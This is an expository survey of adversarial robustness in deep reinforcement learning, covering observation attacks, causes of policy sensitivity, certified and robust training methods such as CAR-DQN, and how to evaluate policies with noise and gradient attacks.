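# Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies and verified training

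## Policies, observations and perturbations

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to control something such as a simulated robot or a video game character. The trained network is called the policy. At every step it receives an observation, typically a list of sensor readings or the pixels of a screen, and computes an action. A small, carefully chosen change to the observation can make an otherwise good policy act badly, and adversarial robustness is the extent to which a policy's behaviour withstands such changes. Some researchers try to increase robustness by training on worst-case bounds, others by training against an attacker. A third approach, from program verification, gives the network a coarse box of neighbouring states instead of the exact state, so that it has only finitely many inputs and a computer can check properties of the finished policy.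 In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues expect this to improve robustness as well, because a small perturbation will often keep the state in the same box and so leave the action unchanged. The main question about this approach is whether one training method can provide both the proof and the robustness.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

At each step, the environment is in a state $s$, which describes it completely. The agent receives an observation of that state, takes an action $a$ and collects a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this process is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps observations to actions. It can be deterministic, giving one action for each observation, or stochastic, giving probabilities from which the agent draws an action. One run from start to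 finish is called a trajectory, or episode.

In *Part 1* of its introduction to reinforcement learning, OpenAI warns that the usual notation for a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, puts the state $s$ where the observation belongs, even when the agent has no direct access to $s$. This is usually harmless, but an attack on observations works by making the observation differ from the true state.

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Most algorithms discount the return by multiplying the reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$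 in $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

### Mountain Car

A small control task that goes back to Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990 shows all of this in two dimensions. A car stands in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, with an engine too weak to drive straight up. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version from a software library of test environments, the state is a pair: the position $x$, between −1.2 and 0.6, and the velocity $v$, between −0.07 and 0.07. The action $a$ is −1 (push left), 0 (coast) or 1 (push right), and the car moves by

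$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps, so the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps.

At its strongest, gravity pulls two and a half times as hard as the engine. A stationary car anywhere between positions −0.386 and 0.386 rolls back to the left even at full throttle. The car therefore has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain speed on the way down. Always pushing in the direction the car is already moving solves the task, because each push adds energy and the swings grow until the car gets over the top.

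Returns from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version of the task. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the action is any force between −1 and 1, the flag stands at 0.45, and the limit is 999 steps. The agent receives 100 for reaching the flag, minus a small penalty for every push. Jin and colleagues also use a real-valued force and a goal at 0.45, but with a reward of −1 per step. A successful run therefore has a positive return in Gymnasium's version and a negative return in theirs.

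### Neural networks as policies

A network for Mountain Car takes two numbers, $x$ and $v$, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights.

Algorithms differ in how they turn the network's last layer into an action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which has one output for each available action. Each output estimates that action's Q-value, and the policy takes the action with the largest estimate. This works for a joystick with at most 18 moves but poorly for a robot arm. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) calculates that three settings for each of seven joints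 already make 2,187 combinations. The paper's algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two networks. The actor outputs the action directly as real numbers, and the critic estimates that action's Q-value, which gives the direction in which to improve the actor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a stochastic policy. For continuous control, the paper's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action. A clipping term in the training objective removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update.

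A perturbed input changes a DQN policy's action only when it changes which Q-value is largest. A DDPG actor's output can shift slightly with any small perturbation, so what matters is how far it shifts.

### The discovery on Atari games

Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could fool an image classifier. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same holds for trained policies. The study took policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) from three training algorithms, including DQN, and altered the images during play. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so rounding to that format would erase the change, and an attacker would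 have to alter the values after any such rounding. Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage; the most effective one against one Pong policy added a fake ball below the real one. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, and attacks computed on one network often worked on another trained on the same game. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) then compared crafted changes with random noise on Pong and found the crafted ones orders of magnitude more effective. The damage depends mostly on the direction of the change, so testing a policy with random noise is a poor measure of its robustness to crafted changes.

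### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) formalizes such attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This extends the ordinary process with a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the observations an adversary may present when the true state is $s$, and an adversary $\nu$, a function that picks one observation $\nu(s)$ from that set. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading and hits a wall, although the plan would have been sound if the reading were right.

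For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value under attack satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\bigr].$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $R$ is the reward for that move. The false observation $\nu(s)$ appears in one place only, inside the policy; rewards and transitions follow the true state. For the worst adversary, the false observation becomes a minimum over the allowed set:

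$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s')\bigr].$$

Because the bracket includes the value of the next state, the worst-case adversary may do less damage now to steer the agent into a state where more damage is possible.

In Mountain Car, suppose the policy pushes in the direction of motion and the adversary can shift the observed velocity by up to 0.003, about 2% of its range. Whenever the car moves more slowly than that, the adversary can flip the sign of the observed velocity, and the policy pushes against the motion. The adversary can't do this at high speed, but the car starts at rest and every push now slows it, so it never reaches high speed. It stays near the valley floor until the 200 steps run out, and the return is −200, the lowest possible. No single wrong push is disastrous,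 and at most of these steps one would hardly matter.

Zhang and colleagues give a starker case with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The best ordinary policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, which makes each state worth 100. An adversary free to present any state as any other induces the wrong action every time, and the value falls to 0. Tossing a coin in every state is worth 50 with or without the adversary, because the policy ignores its input. Complete insensitivity is therefore easy to get, and the difficulty lies in combining it with a good natural return, the total reward a policy collects when nobody perturbs its observations. (Zhang and colleagues also prove theorems about which policies can be optimal under attack; these bear on how to train.)

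In experiments $B(s)$ is nearly always a box around the true state:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s : \max_i |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The maximum norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm, of a perturbation is the largest change in any single component. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits this norm, so every component may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The significance of a budget depends on the scale of the components. In raw Mountain Car units, a budget of 0.003 covers 2% of the range of velocities but less than 0.2% of the range of positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the state for simulated robots and use budgets such as 0.075 for the hopping robot Hopper. For Atari images they use 1/255, which is one brightness level. A policy's attacked return is the total reward it collects under a named attack with a stated budget.

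### What else can go wrong

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or the policy itself. In Mountain Car, an attack on actions would replace the policy's choice of "right" with another action, while a change to the dynamics would make gravity stronger or the car heavier. The usual model for changed dynamics is the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the true state and transitions follow the least favourable probabilities in a given set. In a two-player Markov game, a hostile opponent could push the car, and both players would observe its true position. In these three cases the policy receives correct information about the state, but the effects of its actions are altered. An observation perturbation falsifies that information and leaves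 the dynamics unchanged, so robustness to one kind of attack does not imply robustness to the other.

Ordinary models of partial observation assign fixed probabilities to what the agent observes in each state, so they do not cover an adversary who chooses the observation. A policy can do well on average over those probabilities and still fail on the observation an adversary would choose.

### Certificates and over-approximations

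A failed attack does not show that a stronger one would also fail. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every perturbation within the budget. A step-wise certificate covers a single decision and not the steps after it. For example, it might prove that no change of up to 0.003 alters the push when the car is at position −0.5 with velocity 0.02. A closed-loop certificate covers whole trajectories of the policy and its environment together, for example by proving that the car reaches the flag from every starting position under any perturbation within the budget. Step-wise certificates can sometimes guarantee the outcome of a whole episode. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong policy for which they could prove, at every frame of the games they ran, that no perturbation within the budget changes the action, so the score cannot change either. They judged a guaranteed return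 infeasible for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

A proof of this kind has to cover infinitely many observations or states at once, and computing exactly where they all lead is usually too hard. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a simply shaped set that contains every real possibility and perhaps some impossible ones. For example, suppose every car with a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02 is pushed right. By the equations above, each one ends up with a position between −0.0015 and 0.219 and a velocity between −0.0015 and 0.019. These two ranges form a box, but no car can reach some parts of it. A car that started at 0.2 or below can only reach 0.219 by moving forwards, so the part of the box with position 0.219 and negative velocity is empty. If the box contains no dangerous states, the proof succeeds, because no real car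 can reach one. If the box does contain a dangerous state, that state may be in an empty part, so the check is inconclusive. The empty parts tend to grow over many steps, because each box is the starting point for computing the next.

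## Finding out why a policy is sensitive

The attacks on Atari games showed that small changes to the observation can ruin a policy's performance, but not why. Researchers have since proposed several causes. More than one can affect the same policy, but they produce different symptoms and need different remedies.

### Steep networks and small gaps

A network overreacts to a small change when its output varies steeply with its input. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

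$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The constants of the individual layers multiply, as *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) sets out for policies and critics. Three layers that each stretch differences by at most 4 can together stretch them by up to 64. Nothing in ordinary training keeps this product small. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) therefore divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

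Whether a small change in the observation changes a DQN policy's action depends on how steep the Q-values are relative to the gap between the best and second-best. Suppose a Mountain Car policy with only two actions estimates −59.6 for pushing right and −60.0 for pushing left in some state, so it pushes right. Suppose also that for each unit the observed velocity falls, the estimate for "right" falls by 100 and the estimate for "left" rises by 100. If an adversary lowers the observed velocity by 0.003, the estimates become −59.9 and −59.7, and the policy pushes left. With slopes of 20, the estimates would be −59.66 and −59.94, and the policy would still push right.

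In general, if no Q-value changes by more than $L$ times the perturbation, two of them can approach each other by at most $2L\varepsilon$. The action is therefore safe as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\text{gap}}{2L},$$

which is 0.002 for the steep network above and 0.01 for the flatter one. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a network with $L=1$ by construction, so that half the gap is a guaranteed safe distance.

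Small gaps between the Q-values of different actions are common in reinforcement learning because a Q-value measures the expected return from taking one action and then following the usual policy, which can often make up for a single mistake. An adversary who changes the action at every step reduces the return by far more than the gap.

Flattening the network doesn't always help, because it can also shrink the gap between the top two Q-values. *CROP* (2021) describes this trade-off for a method that averages the Q-values over random noise added to the observation. More noise makes the function smoother but narrows the gap, so the safe distance can get smaller.

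Images add a further difficulty because small effects from many pixels can add up. An 84 by 84 greyscale frame has 7,056 pixels. Suppose each pixel changes a Q-value by only 0.1 per unit of brightness, and an adversary changes every pixel by 0.001 in the harmful direction. The Q-value moves by about 0.7. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.008, 84 times smaller. This accumulation explains much of the difference between the effects of crafted changes and random noise.

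Nie and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of value under attack, building on a result by Zhang and colleagues:

$$\max_s\Bigl[V_\pi(s)-\min_\nu \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\Bigr]\le \alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(s),\pi(\hat s))},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt2\Bigl[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\max|R|.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities differ between the true and the false observation. A policy that hardly reacts to perturbations therefore loses hardly any value, but a policy that reacts strongly may still lose little. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 14,000, while two values can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only for divergences below about 0.0002. The divergence is infinite for a deterministic policy that changes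 its action in even one state.

The more strongly a policy favours its best action, the more sharply its action probabilities can change. Many stochastic policies turn Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, in which a factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the slope of this step is at most $\lambda/2$. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the measured slope at $\lambda=4$ was 1.9996, just under the limit of 2. The experiment perturbed the Q-values directly, so it didn't measure the slope of the network that produces them, which also affects the policy's overall sensitivity.

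In continuous control, the visible symptom of a steep network is jitter, in which actions swing back and forth while the observations barely change. Earlier humanoid-robot projects limited the slope mainly to suppress these oscillations, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026). *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalizes the difference between the action in a state and the average action over all states that could have followed the same predecessor. For a DQN policy, a developer can record the gap between the two highest Q-values at each visited state and compare it with how far small perturbations move the Q-values.

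### Right on average, wrong nearby

A policy can choose well in almost every state and still be vulnerable in all of them, because an allowed perturbation can make each one look like a state where the policy chooses badly. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness of DQN to this possibility. They assume that no allowed perturbation makes a state look like one with a different best action. The best ordinary policy is then also the best policy under attack, because the right action for the false observation is also right for the true state. DQN is trained to find this policy, so its vulnerability must come from how its estimate $Q$ differs from the optimal values $Q^*$.

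The size of the miss depends on how one measures it:

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_p=\Bigl(\int |Q-Q^*|^p\Bigr)^{1/p},\qquad \|Q-Q^*\|_\infty=\sup|Q-Q^*|.$$

With $p=1$, the norm sums the errors over the state space, so a large error in a tiny region adds little to the total. The infinity norm is the largest error anywhere, however small the region.

Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, one action is best in all of them, and an adversary can shift the observed state by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Suppose also that $Q$ is exact except at 50 evenly spaced spikes, each of height 1 and width 0.0001, where the wrong action looks better. The total error is 0.005, and without an attack the policy errs in 0.5% of states. But every state is within 0.01 of a spike, so the adversary can cause a mistake in any state. Narrower spikes would bring the total error and the share of mistakes made without an attack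 arbitrarily close to zero, without making the attack any harder. The infinity norm of the error would still be 1.

Li and colleagues prove the general version. There is a decision process in which, for any finite $p$ and any error $\delta$, some $Q$ within $\delta$ of $Q^*$ in $p$-norm leaves every state open to attack. In the same process, if the infinity-norm error $\delta$ is small enough, the share of vulnerable states is at most $2\varepsilon+O(\delta)$. A small average error therefore does not guarantee robustness, but the theorem does not show that training produces such spikes in error.

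Because nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, DQN reduces the Bellman error instead, the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $TQ(s,a)$, which is the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. In the infinity norm, this substitute is sound. Applying $T$ shrinks the distance between two value functions by at least the factor $\gamma$, so

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-TQ\|_\infty+\gamma\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty,\quad\text{hence}\quad \|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\|Q-TQ\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

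An average Bellman error gives no such control over the largest error, and Li and colleagues construct a process in which it fails.

Their training method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), approximates the infinity norm on each batch of recorded steps:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Bigl|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Bigr|.$$

The inner maximum finds the nearby observation $\hat s$ at which the estimate is furthest from the target. The target comes from the true state because the environment reacts to that state. $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The weights $\alpha_i$ emphasize the recorded steps with the largest errors, and the parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly. When $\lambda$ is near zero, only the worst step counts, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, all steps count equally.

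Li and colleagues trained policies for four Atari games with $\varepsilon=1/255$ and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation in small steps. Each table cell lists the natural return, then the attacked return.

| Game | Average error ($L^1$) | Squared error ($L^2$) | CAR-DQN, $\lambda=1$ | CAR-DQN, $\lambda=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 20.6 / 20.7 |
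| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 31.5 / 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,315 / 19 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 1,326 / 1,316 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 | 40,890 / 36,760 |

The attack removed nearly all the return of the policies trained on average error, while CAR-DQN lost almost nothing. Squared error did no better, except on Freeway, where it gave a mediocre policy that withstood the attack. The method in the last column averages over the recorded steps and keeps only the search for the worst nearby observation, yet most of the robustness remains. The worst case around each visited state therefore matters more than the worst case over all visited states. Training $Q$ to match one target throughout a neighbourhood also makes $Q$ flat there, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from steepness.

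*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to PPO by replacing the error in Q-values with a distance between action probabilities. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), ordinary policy-gradient training also tends to converge to fragile policies.

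The symptom is a Bellman error that is small at the recorded observations but much larger at the worst observation within the perturbation budget. A policy with this symptom has a high natural return and passes tests with random noise.

### Errors that grow through feedback

An action changes the next state, and the next state changes the next action. A small deviation can therefore grow even if the adversary does nothing more. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth with Lyapunov exponents, a tool from the study of chaotic systems. The largest exponent compares two runs that start almost in the same state:

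$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\frac1t\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}.$$

The distance between the runs changes roughly as $e^{\lambda_1 t}$. If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the runs converge. If it is 0.16 per step, the distance grows tenfold every 14 steps, and a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 57 steps. The state has one exponent per dimension, and their sum is the rate at which a small volume of states expands or shrinks. A positive largest exponent with a negative sum indicates chaos, in which neighbouring runs separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region.

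Young and Pugeault tested seven simulated control tasks, from steering a point mass to making a two-legged walker run. They trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains on trajectories it imagines. They displaced the system by 0.0001 from each of 20 starting states and tracked the deviation for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small. As a control, they used an agent that does nothing. Its exponent was zero in every task, so any growth or shrinkage of the deviation came from the policies.

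On the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 made neighbouring runs converge, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. On the three walker tasks and a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaos. In one walking task, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made an SAC policy's motion visibly different after about 50 steps and clearly changed its total reward. But chaotic motion doesn't always lower the reward. On the simple tasks, the rewards of neighbouring runs converged even under Dreamer V3, because its motions kept circling within a high-reward region.

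These experiments displaced the true state once and left the observations correct. A false observation displaces the state indirectly, by changing the action. The exponent therefore measures how fast an existing deviation grows, not how easily an adversary can create one.

Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the growth. During training, they had Dreamer V3 imagine three continuations from the same state and penalized the differences between them. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but stayed positive in all but one. They then added random noise to every observation in six tasks, and the penalized policies scored better in four. Changes in the exponent didn't match changes in these scores well. On Walker Stand the exponent dropped from 0.169 to 0.065 without a clear gain under noise, while on Cartpole Swingup it rose from 0.015 to 0.024 and the policy still coped better. The penalty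 seems to help in ways the exponent doesn't fully measure. Dreamer V3 also contains several networks, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents of this kind, points out that earlier attacks do not show which part of such a learned model fails.

A developer can check for this cause by perturbing a single observation and plotting the distance between the perturbed run and an undisturbed one on a logarithmic scale. A steady rise suggests feedback. The Mountain Car policy that pushes in the direction of motion would pass this test because it recovers from one wrong push. Only a sustained attack keeps the car in the valley.

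### Directions shared across states and games

If one perturbation works on many frames, an adversary can reuse it instead of computing a new one for each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) took a single frame, computed the direction in which the policy's decision changes soonest, and added that pattern to every frame of another episode. Korkmaz also added it to frames from a different game, or to those seen by a policy trained with a different method. Korkmaz kept the pattern small enough that random noise of the same overall size did little harm. Impact is the fraction of the possible score that the policy loses, where 0 means no loss and 1 means it scores as low as an agent that always picks the worst action.

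The results depend on the method used to compute the direction. The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest total change, while the elastic-net method searches for a change concentrated on fewer pixels.

| Game attacked | Random noise | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
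| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Elastic-net patterns did far more damage than noise in every game, including games they didn't come from. Carlini–Wagner patterns from another game had almost no effect in three of the six games. There is therefore good evidence that sensitive directions are shared across states, but only some of them are shared across games.

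The symptom is a shift towards one action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed decisions went to the same action, and the climber got stuck. In JamesBond, one fixed pattern had an impact of 0.61, while patterns computed separately for each frame reached only 0.10. The fixed pattern kept forcing the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough over obstacles, whereas the separate patterns caused varied mistakes. Adding one frame's pattern to a whole episode, with noise of equal size as a control, therefore tests for this cause with little computation.

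Korkmaz's explanation is that the games contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the right action but that tiny changes can alter. Training only for reward does not discourage a policy from using them. Perturbations taken from ordinary policies also damaged policies trained for robustness with Zhang and colleagues' method, with an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared directions as a sign that the policies are approximately linear, since in a linear policy one direction has the same effect in every state. The two explanations are compatible, but the first locates the weakness in the games and the second in the policies. All the policies were variants of DQN trained on Atari images, so the shared directions could come from the games or from what such networks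 tend to learn from any game.

Changes can harm a policy without being computed from it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, shifted, rotated and blurred the frames and changed their brightness. In BankHeist, moving the image by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.99 on the ordinary policy and 1.00 on policies trained to resist perturbations. Blurring, by contrast, ruined the ordinary BankHeist policy but barely affected the one trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. A one-pixel shift can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, which far exceeds a budget of 1/255. The result is therefore consistent with those policies being robust within the budget, but it shows how little the budget covers.

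### Decisions that have to be sharp

Some sensitivity is correct, because nearby states can need different actions. A car approaching an amber light should brake if it can stop before the line and drive on if it can't. A few centimetres separate the two cases, and a policy that ignored this difference would be wrong in one of them. If two states that need different actions lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, an adversary can show the agent the observation halfway between them in both. No policy that sees only the current observation is then guaranteed to act correctly in both.

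The term $2\varepsilon$ in Li and colleagues' theorem arises because even a perfect $Q$ leaves a strip of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of a point where the best action changes. They argue that states in these strips are rare, making up roughly $\varepsilon^d$ of a $d$-dimensional state space. That estimate holds if two actions tie only at isolated points. But in two or more dimensions, when $Q^*$ is continuous, ties must form a whole boundary between regions where different actions are best. The share of states within $\varepsilon$ of this boundary shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

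Rare states can also be important. The Mountain Car policy that pushes in the direction of motion switches its action at velocity zero. Perturbing the observed velocity by up to 0.003 can flip the action in only about 4% of the velocity range, but the car starts in that part of the range. The damage in Mountain Car comes from repeated wrong pushes, whereas one mistake can be enough in the traffic light example, because the value of braking drops abruptly there.

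The task and the perturbation budget determine how much of a policy's sensitivity is unavoidable. On the four Atari games with a budget of 1/255, almost none of it was, since CAR-DQN kept nearly its full return under attack. For other tasks, the developer can put a simulated system in the state that the false observation describes and check whether the policy's action is good there. If it is, the policy responded correctly to false information, and if not, the network is at fault.

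### What a coarser input could change

The experiments on these causes changed the training or the perturbation but not the form of the network's input, so the effect of a coarser input has to be inferred from the mechanisms. In the approach of Jin and colleagues, for example, the policy receives a box of neighbouring states instead of the exact state.

The policy is no longer steep inside a box, because every state in the box produces the same action. It can still be steep between boxes, because adjacent boxes are different inputs to the network, which may give them very different actions. A small perturbation to a state near an edge may therefore still change the action sharply.

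Narrow spikes disappear too. In the example with 50 spikes, boxes of width 0.02 would leave 50 inputs, and a developer could check the action for each one. The policy may still be wrong throughout a box that the agent rarely visits during training. Checking every box is feasible only when the input has few dimensions. A grid of 100 by 100 boxes gives Mountain Car 10,000 inputs, but an image of 7,056 pixels has $2^{7056}$ versions even if each pixel can only be black or white.

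Small changes to many pixels are much less effective if most pixels stay within their brightness band, but shifts and rotations change pixel brightness by much more than that. A policy that received a list of object positions instead of an image would have no pixels to perturb, but attacks would then target the program that extracts those positions from the image.

Boxes don't remove feedback, because it acts through the environment. They can make the initial wrong action less frequent, but they can't stop its consequences from growing. They may even weaken the policy's corrections, because two runs inside the same box receive the same action, so the policy does nothing to bring them back together.

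No representation removes the need for sharp decisions, and a coarse one can add errors. A box that spans the point where the car has to switch from driving on to braking gets a single action, which is wrong on one side of that point even when the observation is unperturbed.

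## Measuring robustness by attack

If a policy averages a return of 300 under some attack, its worst-case return at that budget is at most 300. A high return under attack doesn't prove that the policy is robust, because a stronger attack at the same budget might lower it. An evaluation is therefore only as reliable as its strongest attack, and most misleading results come from attacks that were weaker than they appeared.

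### Fixing the conditions

An evaluator first decides what the attacker knows and may change. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and can compute how the action responds to each component of the observation. A black-box attacker can only run the policy and watch what it does. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the common assumption that the attacker knows the policy and may perturb every observation, but can't alter the environment and doesn't know its dynamics.

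Keeping the weights secret gives little protection. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried a black-box method called snooping. It trains an imitation of the policy on 100 recorded episodes, attacks the imitation, and shows the same false observations to the real policy. Snooping cut the return of an ordinary policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from 7,117 to 1,637, compared with 1,836 for the white-box attack it was based on.

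The budget usually applies to normalized observations, which the evaluator computes by subtracting each component's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.05 then allows an error in each component of up to 5% of its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation in Mountain Car is 0.3 for position and 0.03 for velocity. A normalized budget of 0.1 allows errors of up to 0.03 in position and 0.003 in velocity. A budget of 0.03 in raw units would allow the same error in position but ten times the error in velocity, enough to make a fairly fast car appear to be moving in the opposite direction.

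Normalization uses means and standard deviations from the states a policy visited during training, so the same budget can correspond to different physical errors for two policies. An evaluator should keep these statistics with the policy and also state the budget in raw units for each sensor.

After fixing the conditions, the evaluator measures the natural return, runs random noise as a control, and then runs several kinds of attack. The evaluator should report the lowest return under attack alongside the natural return, with the spread across independently trained policies.

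### Random noise as a control

A random-noise test adds an error drawn between −ε and ε to each component of the observation at every step. This imitates an imprecise sensor, and a policy that fails the test is unfit for use even without an adversary. But passing it is weak evidence that a policy can withstand an adversary, because random errors mostly cancel across components, such as the pixels of an Atari frame, and across time steps.

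The Mountain Car policy that pushes in the direction of motion shows the second effect. An adversary who can shift the observed velocity by 0.003 keeps the car in the valley. Under random noise of the same size, a car moving at 0.001 gets a wrong push only a third of the time. The other pushes add energy, so the car speeds up, and once its speed exceeds 0.003 the noise can no longer flip the sign of the observed velocity.

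A policy can score far higher under random noise than under attack. Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN policy for Pong with a budget of 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The policy kept its perfect score of 21 under random noise but scored −21, the lowest possible, under their strongest attack. Returns under noise should therefore be reported in a separate column from returns under attack.

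### Attacks on one decision at a time

Most attacks pick a score that measures harm and follow its gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the observation raises the score fastest. For DQN policies the standard choice is PGD. It starts from the true observation and takes $K$ steps of size $\varepsilon/K$, so that it can't leave the permitted box:

$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\hat s^{\,k}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\hat s^{k}}H\bigl(Q(\hat s^{\,k},\cdot),a^*\bigr),\qquad \hat s^{\,0}=s.$$

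Here $a^*$ is the action the policy would take without the attack, and the cross-entropy $H$ grows as the probability the network assigns to $a^*$ shrinks. The attack counts as successful if the policy takes any other action, even a harmless one.

The critic attack aims at harm directly. It looks for the false observation whose action has the lowest estimated value in the true state:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}Q\bigl(s,\pi(\hat s)\bigr).$$

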